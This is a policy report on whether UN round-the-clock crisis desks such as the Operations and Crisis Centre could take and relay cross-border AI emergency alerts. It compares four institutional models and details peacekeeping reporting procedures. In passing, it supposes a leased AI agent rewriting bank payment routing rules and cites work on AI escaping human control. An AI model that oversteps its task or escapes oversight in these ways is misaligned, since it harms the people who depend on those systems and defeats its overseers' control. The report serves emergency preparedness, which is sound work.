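# Could the UN's 24-hour crisis desks handle AI emergency alerts?

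## What a 24-hour alert desk does and which UN offices run one

People staff a duty desk at all hours to take the first call or message about an event. Fire services, airlines and foreign ministries run such desks, and the United Nations has its own, built for peacekeeping, staff safety and natural disasters. The best known is the Watch Room of the United Nations Operations and Crisis Centre (UNOCC) in New York. The Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) keeps an emergency line in Geneva.

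Nobody has an equivalent for artificial intelligence. Several countries acted separately, each on its own timetable, against sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, then argued that there are no diplomatic channels for a fast joint response to AI harms, except where a harm fits an older category. Its example was cybercrime, for which the Budapest Convention has a 24-hour network that only the treaty's parties can use, and only for police cooperation.

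Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues in the TIME opinion article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that every country should name a 24-hour contact point and that the UN should oversee the international side. He wants governments to link what they already have, without creating a new agency. He does not say which UN office should receive the alerts. The existing crisis desks are obvious candidates, but that is an inference from his argument.

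### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an AI-related event that threatens severe harm across borders and that one country cannot handle alone, even if AI's role is only suspected. This closely follows Truby's definition of an extraordinary event arising from the development, use or malfunction of AI. Truby insists that the definition also cover cases where AI is one of several plausible causes.

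His reason is that in its first hours an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, with card payments failing, ambulances going to the wrong address and internet access cutting in and out. Investigators might establish only much later, if ever, that an AI system was behind it. If a desk accepted only proven cases, its staff would hear of most emergencies too late for a warning to help. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same prediction in nearly the same words as Truby, so it hardly counts as independent support. It adds that an AI malfunction could spread through connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days.

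Including suspected cases could bring in too many alerts, since someone will suspect AI in almost any large outage. The other parts of the definition have to keep the numbers down. A duty officer can ask a caller how bad the harm is and which countries it has reached without knowing what caused it, and most outages will fail at least one of those two tests. The capacity test is harder to apply, because few governments announce in the first hour that they cannot cope, and a duty officer in New York is badly placed to say so for them. Truby also wants written criteria for when a suspicion is credible enough to act on. Governments would have to agree on those beforehand, because they would be hard to negotiate during an outage.

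### The six steps of an alert

A warning goes through six steps from the person who first sees trouble to the people who can act on it: detect, notify, confirm the sender, triage, relay, and call decision-makers together. An invented case shows what each step requires.

Early one Sunday, card payments begin to fail in three neighbouring countries. Engineers at a payment processor discover that something has been rewriting the rules that route transactions between banks. The processor leases an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to do overnight maintenance. The agent's credentials appear beside some of the changes. The agent may have malfunctioned, or a thief may have stolen its credentials. By four in the morning the engineers still cannot tell, and pharmacies in one of the countries have stopped dispensing.

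Detection is technical work done at the company or in a national cyber agency, not at the UN. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists detection and early warning among the main challenges in preparing for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A duty desk would not make detection easier. Its staff might read about the payment failures in the news, but they would not see the engineers' logs.

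The company calls its national cyber agency, and the agency's duty officer calls the UN desk. Her call is the notification, the first report from a government, company or institute of a known or suspected incident. She needs a number that works on a Sunday and her superiors' permission to use it, but she does not need to explain the routing rules. Peacekeeping missions already report to New York this plainly. The UN Department of Peace Operations, in *Integrated Reporting from Peacekeeping Operations to UNHQ* (2019), asks missions to cover who, what, when, where, why and how in a Flash Report, a short, urgent report to UNOCC about a serious incident, and allows them to give a spoken report first. In the payments case, the answer to "why" is that nobody knows, but the AI agent is one possibility.

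When a stranger calls claiming to speak for a government, the UN officer takes her name, hangs up, and dials the number that his own list gives for her agency. The check takes a couple of minutes if the list is current, but may take the rest of the night if it still shows somebody who left last year. Calling back is more important now that callers can clone voices. Truby proposes that governments keep authenticated analogue channels such as radio, which would help if the telephone network itself came under suspicion.

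The officer must confirm that the call really came from the agency, but does not have to confirm that the agency's information is correct. Similarly, the peacekeeping procedure lets a mission include unverified information in a Flash Report, provided the mission clearly marks it as unverified and verifies it as soon as possible.

The next step is triage, which means sorting notifications by urgency and severity to decide whom to tell and how fast. Part of this takes only good sense and a written scale. Anyone with crisis-room experience can see that failing payments and closed pharmacies in three countries are worse than a broken chatbot. But the officer also has to ask whether other processors lease the same agent, and whether cutting off its credentials would end the trouble or freeze payments in ten more countries. The answers determine whether three governments or eighty need to know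 by morning. The officer cannot work them out from a telephone call, so he needs an on-call specialist, an expert who is not at the desk but must answer within a set time.

UNOCC has used expertise from elsewhere in the UN before. UNITAR (2013), the UN's training and research institute, described how its satellite programme sent analysis from a production centre at CERN in Geneva to UNOCC in New York, through focal points at both ends. The Watch Room could therefore use satellite evidence without hiring its own image analysts. However, this was a regular feed, and a commitment to answer unexpected questions in the middle of the night would be much more demanding.

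Relay means passing a notification or alert to named recipients without judging its technical content. An alert is what the desk sends on after some checking. UNOCC already relays Flash Reports to key headquarters staff day and night. The work requires a distribution list and careful wording. A message summarized twice can change from "the agent's credentials appear beside some of the changes" to "AI attacks banks", so a careful officer forwards the sender's own words and marks what remains unverified. Someone must also decide in advance who may see what, because details such as how the routing rules changed could help future attackers as well as future victims.

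Finally, somebody has to bring the decision-makers together, in this case officials from the three governments, the processor, the company that built the agent and perhaps a senior UN official. UNITAR reported that UNOCC offered senior leaders a round-the-clock telephone connection service, so the UN has experience connecting such calls. It is harder to give a junior officer the standing to wake an Under-Secretary-General on thin evidence without losing their good reputation when the alarm proves false. The officer can connect the call without technical advice, although the people on it will need some.

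Detection and the harder part of triage require technical knowledge. The rest requires a staffed phone, a contact list and the authority to wake people, all of which the UN has for its current work. The contact list is the weak point because it consists of missions, security officers and disaster authorities, none of whom would know which AI agent a payment processor leases.

### The Secretariat, and why its head can convene but not command

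UNOCC and OCHA belong to the UN Secretariat, the international civil service that does the organisation's daily work under the Secretary-General (António Guterres in 2026). People often use "the UN" to mean either the Secretariat or the member states, but the difference matters a lot for an alert desk. The 193 member states, which all sit in the General Assembly and fifteen at a time in the Security Council, set the Secretariat's tasks and approve its budget. They also decide on changes to the UN's structure, including under the current reform programme (Global Issues, *UN80 Initiative*, 2026).

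The Secretary-General does not direct the UN's specialized agencies. The World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization each have their own founding treaty, member governments, budget and head. Truby points to the World Health Organization's power to declare global health emergencies, but states gave that power to one agency under the International Health Regulations. They have given the Secretariat no comparable power for AI.

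The standard terms in *Operations Assistant*, a vacancy notice from the UN Department of Safety and Security (UNDSS), make Secretariat staff subject to the Secretary-General's authority and to assignment by him. Within the mandates and money that member states have approved, he could tell the Watch Room to start a list of national AI contacts, but he could not make any ministry name a contact. The UN Charter describes him as the organisation's chief administrative officer and lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security, but it gives him no power to issue orders to governments. The Security Council can bind them, though any of its five permanent members can veto a decision of substance.

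The Secretary-General can still invite, propose and press, and Guterres did so repeatedly in 2026. On 16 September he told journalists that governments carry the main responsibility for protecting people from AI threats, and he urged the countries with the most advanced AI to open contacts and exchange information, according to *Tổng thư ký Liên hợp quốc* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. He liked the idea of a serious international summit but thought the following week's gathering of leaders in New York came too soon to prepare one. In November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls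 for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A UN alert desk would depend on that openness about incidents, which the Secretary-General could only ask for.

The same limit applies to the teams that the UN sends to assess disasters. Their manual, OCHA's *UNDAC Handbook* (2025), describes respect for sovereignty as a founding principle and states that international assistance requires the consent of the affected country. A desk may pass on a warning without that consent, but governments can accept or refuse whatever follows.

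### Four offices and their hours

UNOCC, which dates from early 2013, is staffed at all hours. It maintains global situational awareness, which means tracking current events and what they mean for decision-makers, and it supports headquarters in responding to crises in mission areas. According to a UNOCC vacancy notice republished on a jobs site, the centre is under the Secretary-General's Executive Office, and applicants should expect night and weekend shifts in the Watch Room.

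OCHA, which coordinates international relief, seems to have less cover at night. The handbook gives an emergency number for its Emergency Response Section in Geneva, "normally manned 24/7 by the Duty Officer". The secretariat of INSARAG, the international search-and-rescue network that OCHA supports, lists the same number as a duty officer's mobile, for emergencies only. The Guide to Humanitarian Law describes a disaster response system that operates twenty-four hours a day, but a mobile number suggests one person on call rather than a team working in shifts.

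The Department of Safety and Security (UNDSS) protects UN staff and premises around the world. Officers at its Global Security Information Centre work in shifts around the clock to receive and evaluate reports from the field and alert the regional desks at headquarters to threats. The centre's regular contacts are the UN's own field security officers, so a call from a national AI institute would be unusual.

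Of the four offices, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) has the remit closest to AI, but it has no visible night cover. The General Assembly established it on 1 January 2025, and it describes itself as the focal point for digital and emerging technologies across the UN system. ODET's *Who we are* lists its work as advising UN leaders, promoting digital cooperation, supporting policy talks, coordinating UN bodies and following up the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital policy. ODET has offices in New York, Geneva and Valencia but advertises no duty desk, emergency number or opening hours. It probably keeps office hours, so a call at night or on a weekend might go unanswered.

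## Four views on where AI alerts should go

Governments could send AI alerts to the UN's existing crisis desks, although those desks weren't set up to judge AI incidents. They could create a new specialist desk, or have a crisis desk receive the alerts and a technical office assess them. Or they could leave the UN out and let the states and companies that run the most advanced AI warn one another.

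Most people who write about international AI emergencies propose agencies, treaties or reporting laws without saying which desk would take a call outside office hours. Parts of each argument in this section are therefore inferred.

### Use the desks the UN already has

There appears to be no published proposal that names UNOCC or OCHA as the place to send AI alerts. When the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2024) wrote a briefing note on AI, it treated the technology as a tool that aid workers should learn to use safely and effectively. So the case for the existing desks has no known author, but it would run roughly like this:

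1. An AI emergency can cross borders within hours, so somebody must be awake to take the first call.
2. UNOCC already staffs a desk around the clock, and OCHA has a duty officer on call.
3. Almost every government belongs to the UN and could call these desks without first joining a smaller club.
4. Taking a call, checking who is calling and passing on the message require little knowledge of AI.
5. A new desk would take years to negotiate and fund, and an emergency might come sooner.

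**Conclusion:** governments should send AI alerts to the desks that the UN already runs.

Truby comes closest to this view. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, an unsigned article that closely follows his, asks for a "designated global coordinator" who could convene governments, technical experts, police and disaster specialists at short notice. It argues for basing this role in the UN because the UN includes countries that competing coalitions would leave out and can support countries with no advanced AI of their own. It also argues that the UN would make emergency powers over digital systems used by billions of people more legitimate and more restrained.

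The arguments about inclusion and support also apply to a duty desk, but the argument about restraint mostly does not, because a desk that relays messages has no emergency powers to restrain. A coordinator who can summon governments would also be far more senior than a duty officer. The Watch Room could relay messages for the coordinator, but that is a much smaller role than the one in the article.

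Truby has since written a second TIME article, about a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he wants a UN-backed framework with agreed crisis triggers and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. Much of the article is about how people might negotiate with the AI itself, so that channel is probably not a phone number for cyber agencies. The proposal still shows that he prefers one UN-backed route to several national or corporate ones.

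The best evidence for relying on what already exists comes from Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that rivalry between the US and China has made binding AI agreements nearly impossible, and that a crisis might briefly make them possible. They used interviews and desk research to compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Their case studies suggest that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. In 2008, for example, central banks and finance ministries already had people and powers.

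This gives the case for UNOCC only limited support. There are only three cases, and Wilkinson and colleagues mainly want to explain which crises lead to lasting reform, not who should take the first call. The institutions that acted quickly in 2008 also knew a great deal about banking. The World Health Organization existed before COVID-19 too, but they judge that it was already too weak to become an effective coordinator. For AI, the existing bodies they most want to strengthen are national AI safety institutes and networks of technical experts. They write that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with the technology.

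WannaCry is a better test of what a simple relay could do. Within a day, the ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An earlier call could have helped the trusts even if they did not understand the malware. An independent security researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Generalists could have passed on a warning sooner, but they would have needed specialists to tell them what advice to include.

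### Build a specialist desk

For people who want a specialist desk, passing on the message is the easy part. Their argument, put in terms of alerts, is:

1. An alert is useful only if it tells its recipients how serious the danger is and what they can do about it.
2. Working this out for an AI incident takes people who understand the systems and can question the companies that run them.
3. Generalist duty officers would pass on too much, or hold back reports that they did not understand.
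4. Governments that receive many alerts which come to nothing will stop reacting to them.
5. States have already agreed on specialist arrangements for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, so they could do so for AI.

**Conclusion:** states should build a desk whose own staff can assess AI incidents.

The worry about noise depends on who receives the alert. If the Watch Room forwarded the report about the failing card payments to eighty governments without comment, a well-staffed cyber agency could search its own banks' records for the same AI agent's credentials. A small state without such an agency would learn only that something had gone wrong abroad and that it might be next. Unassessed alerts would therefore be least useful to the countries that most need the UN's help, and helping those countries is one of the main reasons for using the UN.

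Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate AI, and provide a trusted forum for sharing information about the risks of the most advanced systems. It would not license every model. Both served on the UN's AI advisory body and want the UN involved, but they think waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could start without it. They do not mention a desk staffed at night, although an agency that dealt with incidents would presumably need one.

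They would start without waiting for the United States and China. That is easier with standards than with alerts, because the companies behind the most advanced AI are overwhelmingly in those two countries, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. A specialist desk without the two countries might have excellent staff but seldom hear a company's own account of what had happened.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) sets out a more ambitious plan. A largely Chinese writing group produced the report with contributors from several other countries. It proposes a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly and built on ODET and other UN bodies, to strengthen emergency response and the sharing of risk information across borders. It also calls for governments to be able to act together quickly to suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous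 deployments or restrict financial flows. Hall is among the contributors, so the report is not wholly independent of her article with Chesterman.

The World Internet Conference's model for notification is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges its parties to report immediately any accident that may have radiological safety implications for other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the same convention, along with the International Health Regulations and the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The nuclear convention is an attractive model because the duty is short and clear. However, a similar duty for AI would depend much more on the honesty of whoever had the evidence. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation with their own instruments, which makes a nuclear accident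 hard to keep quiet, but they cannot normally read an AI company's logs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) against the criticisms that states disagree about the risks, that software is intangible, unlike nuclear material, and that the IAEA has failed. On the last point, it says that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. An AI counterpart might also take a long time to build. The IAEA's first safeguards guidelines, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and inspections became extensive later.

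The criticism about software matters less for a desk than for an inspectorate, because a duty officer does not have to count or track anything. Disagreement about risk also matters somewhat less, because governments that argue about whether AI might escape control can still agree that closed pharmacies do harm. The history of the safeguards shows that a specialist body can start small and grow, but also that the growth may take decades.

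Another proposal is to monitor AI rather than wait for a call. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank, wants a permanent, independent observatory to track artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to the South Asia Foresight Network's *A Race Against Time*, the observatory would detect early warning signs and give member states guidance in real time. It would help only if it could see what was happening inside AI companies, and a duty desk has the same problem on a smaller scale.

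### Let an existing desk take the call and a technical office assess it

The compromise starts from the fact that answering a telephone and investigating an AI system are different jobs.

1. Somebody must answer at all hours, but only a few calls will need an AI specialist.
2. The UN already has people who can answer, check the caller and relay a message.
3. A technical office can keep specialists on call for less money than a full night shift would cost.
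4. A written protocol can connect the desk to the specialists fast enough for their advice to be useful.

**Conclusion:** an existing UN desk should take AI notifications, and a technical office should assess them.

Part of this idea comes from Wilkinson and colleagues, who suggest that ODET could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, because an organisation can use its own protocols whenever a crisis affects its mandate, without the diplomatic agreement a treaty needs. They also want states to agree in advance on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk that nobody should accept, so that crossing one would trigger a protocol. Their example is threat reporting when AI helps somebody design a biological weapon. They do not suggest that ODET should answer emergency calls or work with UNOCC, so joining the two offices is an inference.

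A protocol for the payments case could fit on one page. The Watch Room officer would ask what has failed, which countries it has reached and why the caller suspects an AI system. If the incident exceeded an agreed level of severity, the officer would telephone the on-call specialist, who might have thirty minutes to advise on whom to warn. If nobody answered, the officer would send the alert anyway and mark it as unassessed. That last rule matters most because without it, dividing the work would add another point at which a warning could be delayed over a weekend.

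The technical half is harder to fill because ODET's policy work does not prepare its staff for the technical part of triage. Chatham House looks for this skill in the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes run joint tests and have agreements with leading AI companies, which give them access that other institutions lack. In its recommendations, Chatham House calls the institutes' international network the most viable future home for rapid-response teams of technical experts. Under the split arrangement, the UN desk might therefore have to call someone outside the UN.

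Governments may disagree about whose experts to trust. Chatham House thinks it is most feasible to start with allied countries that already trust each other and share intelligence, and it mentions the G7, the EU, ASEAN and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership as possible foundations. This makes sense for a team that needs secret information. But a government outside the alliance might not want its rivals' institutes to assess an incident on its own networks, and it might doubt their verdict if a rival country's company made the suspect system. The UN could keep a list of specialists from several blocs, but that would mean more calls in the middle of the night and perhaps conflicting advice.

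The specialist need not always be an AI specialist. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes. They also think that responses to narrow technical crises in one sector are easier to coordinate than responses to broad disruption. In the payments case, someone who knows how banks clear transactions may be more useful in the first hour than an expert on language models. A good protocol would therefore route calls partly by what had broken, which would also make it work better when AI turns out not to have been involved.

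### Keep alerts between the states and companies that run frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies build. The case for leaving the UN out begins with what those companies know:

1. Companies hold most of the information about what their AI systems can do and how they fail.
2. They will share it quickly only with people whom they trust to protect it.
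3. A UN desk answers to 193 states, including rivals, and cannot order a company to switch anything off.
4. A national agency can compel a company to report and can help it to contain the damage.
5. Governments that need to warn each other can do so directly, and faster than through the UN.

**Conclusion:** companies should notify their own governments, and those governments should warn others through channels of their choice.

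*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for the company's part. Before releasing a frontier system, its provider would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens such a claim, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The provider would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the system, and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

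Ortega bases these rules on US practice in nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. He reasons that the worst accidents in those fields could kill thousands of people in a short time, and that AI may soon pose threats of the same size. The definition usefully includes near misses, so an agency could learn of a weakness before anybody exploited it. It would also produce many notifications that other countries have no urgent need to see, which is a good reason for a national agency to read them first.

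In the payments case, the 24-hour period might start late. The company that first saw the trouble only leased the AI agent, and the duty to report falls on the agent's provider, which may not yet know that anything is wrong. Ortega acknowledges that customers and other developers may need a way to report too. Twenty-four hours is also a long time for an alarm, and European deadlines are longer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. These are upper limits, and a sensible company would call earlier. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to delay reporting while they consult lawyers.

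A national agency that hears from a company within the hour could still call the UN in New York five minutes later. Even supporters of using UNOCC would probably want companies to call their own governments first, because those governments can legally compel them to answer questions. The disagreement is over how a government should then alert others.

The evidence for a smaller circle is mostly political. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall observed that his article did not mention the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit in Évian in June. Companies and leading governments therefore already meet without the UN. A White House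 adviser has rejected global governance of AI outright, according to Common Dreams.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect multilateral talks that need consensus to be too slow for an emergency. They recommend back-channels like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and they urge companies to expand emergency channels with their own governments. Their concern about speed is sound for negotiations, but it doesn't apply to a duty desk, because the officer there can forward a message without consensus.

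Governments also have technical channels that are neither secret nor part of the UN. National computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, exchange warnings through associations such as FIRST (worldwide) and APCERT (Asia-Pacific). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' ability to notify others of AI risks partly by whether their national team belongs to such an association. Membership shows that a country has somebody to call, but not that the person would recognise an AI incident or have permission to discuss one.

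The main difficulty with this view is that countries outside the circle may not be warned. Three neighbouring states whose pharmacies have closed may host no frontier company and belong to no privileged forum. They would depend on a government that had the facts choosing to telephone them in the middle of its own crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues describe something similar after 2008, when countries with little say in the negotiations had to live with rules that others had written. A defender could argue that a late warning from a well-informed government is better than an early one from a desk that knows almost nothing, which is sometimes true, but a government can send both.

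### The premises on which the views part

Much of the dispute is about how to balance reach and trust. If more governments receive an alert, fewer will be taken by surprise, but companies and security agencies will want to put less in it. A desk could ease this trade-off by sending a short warning to everyone and the technical details to a few. Skill and cost also conflict, because it is expensive to keep specialists on duty around the clock for calls that seldom come. Whether the UN has the mandate is a more factual question, and the answer may be different for relaying a message than for declaring an emergency.

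| Premise | Existing UN desks | Specialist desk | Split the work | Outside the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** who must hear first? | All governments, from the first day | Members of the new body, and in time all governments | All governments | States and companies that run frontier AI; others when those states choose |
| **Mandate:** who may act? | Present crisis mandates are wide enough to relay AI alerts | States must agree on a new mandate | Present mandates cover the call; a protocol covers the assessment | National law and direct agreements are enough |
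| **Skill:** where must it be? | A relay needs little of it | At the desk, at all hours | On call, within minutes | In the companies and national agencies that already have it |
| **Trust:** why would anyone call? | The UN is open to all and belongs to no bloc | Experts know what to do with sensitive reports | Callers trust the desk and accept the choice of experts | People share secrets only within a small circle |
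| **Cost:** who pays, and for what? | The UN, for training and a new contact list | Member states, for a new body and night shifts | The UN and the technical office, for on-call staff and exercises | Companies and national governments, for their own staff |

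## How the UN Operations and Crisis Centre receives and passes on reports

If governments sent AI alerts to an existing UN desk, the Watch Room would probably take most of the calls. Its staff have a written procedure for urgent reports and years of practice using it. But the procedure is designed for reports that come from UN field missions and go to UN officials.

### A centre built from older desks

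UNOCC followed a long series of attempts to keep the UN's leaders informed, many of which failed because member states were suspicious of them. Willmot (2017) describes these attempts in *Improving U.N. Situational Awareness*, written for the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington. She worked in UNOCC's main predecessor and helped to set up UNOCC itself, so she knows the history first-hand but isn't a neutral source.

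In 1987 the Secretary-General created an office of about twenty people to gather information and warn him of trouble. Other departments would not share what they knew, and the staff ended up summarising the news until his successor closed the office in 1992. In 1995 the UN's humanitarian department tried to monitor more than 100 countries for signs of coming emergencies. Its very small staff could not keep up with the data, and the project closed in 1998 without issuing a single warning of armed conflict. In 2000 a panel on peace operations proposed a central analysis body. Some governments saw it as a UN intelligence agency that might pry into their internal affairs, and the member states declined to pay for it.

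Round-the-clock desks were easier to set up. The Peacekeeping Situation Center opened in 1993 to link missions in the field, headquarters and diplomats in New York. In August 2003 a bomb at the UN's headquarters in Baghdad killed 22 of its staff, and a later inquiry called for a 24-hour operations centre for staff security. That led to a communications centre in the new Department of Safety and Security. In 2013 the Secretariat combined the two desks as UNOCC and borrowed more staff from the UN's political, public information, relief, human rights and development offices. The Secretariat used existing resources and asked for no new posts, so it did not need the member states' approval.

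Willmot concludes that governments are more willing to pay for information that protects UN staff than for information about looming conflicts. An AI alert desk would not fit neatly into either category. It would wait for governments to call, which should worry them less than a UN office that sought out their secrets. Waiting for calls would also keep it from ending up like the humanitarian project, whose staff tried to watch everything. But an alert could still embarrass the country whose company had built the system.

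### Who governs UNOCC and whom it serves

According to an undated UNOCC vacancy notice, the centre reports to the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, in the Secretary-General's Executive Office, and, on peacekeeping matters, to the Under-Secretary-General for Peace Operations. A Client Board of the heads of the departments and agencies that use the centre gives it strategic direction. Day to day, UNOCC comes under an office that the political and peacekeeping departments share.

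A second undated notice from UNOCC gives much the same account. Willmot also placed UNOCC in the Executive Office in 2017, so its place there is fairly certain, even though job advertisements aren't the best source on governance. The extent of the Client Board's power is less clear. If the Secretary-General wanted the Watch Room to take AI alerts, the instruction would presumably come through the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, because AI isn't a peacekeeping matter. The client departments might still object if the new work took staff away from their own work. ODET, or any other office that wanted the centre to take technology seriously, would benefit from a seat on the board.

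The centre serves senior UN officials. Its staff collect, check and summarise overnight reports in time for early-morning updates. They produce a daily report for the Secretary-General and his senior managers, and briefing notes on peacekeeping for the departments concerned. They also issue special reports and alerts during crises and, less often, longer analysis. When Willmot wrote, UNOCC had about thirty staff, only three of them in its analysis team.

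### How an urgent report reaches New York

The UN Department of Peace Operations illustrates its 2019 reporting procedure with an imaginary mission in a country called Equatorial Kundu. At about 05:25, attackers fire eight mortar shells at a UN camp. Six land inside, and one peacekeeper is slightly injured. If Equatorial Kundu were five hours ahead of New York, it would be 00:25 at headquarters, and the Watch Room would be on its night shift.

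The soldiers at the camp first tell the mission's Joint Operations Centre, a 24-hour information hub at mission headquarters. They should do this as soon as possible, ideally within an hour. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Operations Centres (JOC)* (2019) requires every mission to have such a centre, to make it a priority when the mission starts, and to keep it open until shortly before the mission ends. Keeping somebody on watch at all times takes at least six duty officers. The centre's chief, deputy or senior reporting officer is on call at night. The military, police and security operations centres should be in the same place, so the duty officer doesn't have to go far to ask about the shells.

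The duty officer compares the accounts that come in. If the soldiers, the security section and a local aid group all report the attack, the centre tries to resolve any contradictions before writing it up. The centre's chief then approves the Flash Report. The mission's Chief of Staff must sign off the daily report but does not have to approve this one, so a single official already on call can release it.

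The mission may telephone New York before it writes a report. In 2019 UNOCC had four regional desks: the Middle East and North Africa; East and Southern Africa; Central and West Africa; and the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Each had a phone line that bypassed the UN switchboard. The written report follows by ordinary or encrypted e-mail, depending on how sensitive it is, and can take any form the sender chooses.

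The Watch Room then informs key headquarters staff, at night if necessary. Its officers are expected to call the mission back with any questions. The mission sends updates as it learns more, and a fuller casualty report follows if UN personnel have died or been seriously injured. The procedure sets a one-hour target for field units but no time limit for the Watch Room, and it does not define key staff. Experienced officers presumably know whom to call about a mortar attack but might not know whom to call about an AI agent, so a protocol for AI alerts would need a list of names and a deadline.

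Routine reporting is much slower:

| | Flash Report | Daily report |
|---|---|---|
| **When it is due** | As soon as possible after the incident | By 05:00 New York time, Monday to Friday |
| **What it covers** | One urgent event | The 24 hours up to midnight local time; on Mondays, the weekend and the day before it as well |
| **Format** | Free | Set headings, beginning with highlights |
| **Who approves it** | Chief of the Joint Operations Centre | The mission's Chief of Staff |
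| **How it travels** | E-mail to UNOCC, perhaps after a telephone call | Upload to a secure database that authorised staff can read |

If the mission left the mortar attack for its daily report, headquarters might not read about it until more than 28 hours after the first shell, or more than three days if the attack came on a Friday. The deadline is early to suit UNOCC's morning updates, and missions have to shift their timetable when New York changes its clocks. An AI emergency would have to go by the fast route, but a daily digest could suit less pressing matters, such as near misses that a company had already contained.

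The department's examples of events that deserve a Flash Report include election results, air crashes, Ebola outbreaks and earthquakes. AI isn't among them, but the list is open-ended, and any event in the mission area that might disrupt the mission's work qualifies. So if card payments failed across a country that hosted peacekeepers, their operations centre could send a Flash Report the same night under the existing rules, and the report wouldn't have to mention AI.

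The procedure was due for review by June 2021. The UN released it to the public in October 2022, and no replacement appears to be public, so details such as the division into four desks may be out of date.

### What happens when the UN activates its crisis procedures

Most Flash Reports do not start a wider response. If a mission's leaders decide they need one, they activate their crisis procedures and tell UNOCC in a Flash Report. Headquarters has two levels of response. Under "enhanced monitoring", the peacekeeping department watches a worsening situation more closely but makes decisions in the usual way. Under crisis response, it shortens the usual steps so that departments can decide and act together sooner. An AI incident would first have to meet the UN's definition of a crisis, which is not certain.

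Two groups then run the response. The Crisis Management Team consists of senior leaders from across the UN. Its chair, the Crisis Manager, is usually the Under-Secretary-General for Peace Operations when the crisis concerns a peacekeeping mission. An Operations Coordination Body of more junior officials handles the daily work of developing recommendations, sharing information and agreeing on what the UN will say in public. UNOCC serves as the Crisis Management Team's secretariat. A UNOCC vacancy notice lists this among an officer's duties without giving details, but a secretariat normally connects people to the call, circulates papers and records decisions, all of which an AI emergency would require.

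Reporting also becomes more detailed. In a disaster with mass casualties, the mission sends a daily table of how many staff are safe, injured, dead or missing, and counts people as missing until somebody has reached them directly. The UN adopted the table after the 2010 Haiti earthquake so that its public statements would all use the same figures. In the payments case, a similar table of the countries affected, the services down and the systems under suspicion would help. Without one, three ministries and a payment processor could easily put out four different accounts within hours.

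The UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations' *Essential Capabilities for Crisis Management Manual* offers the best support in the UN's own guidance for giving such work to UNOCC. It argues that nobody can reliably predict what form the next crisis will take, so missions should prepare for the tasks that most crises have in common instead of planning for each type. For instance, leaders need to be kept informed after an earthquake or a coup, and they would need the same after an AI failure.

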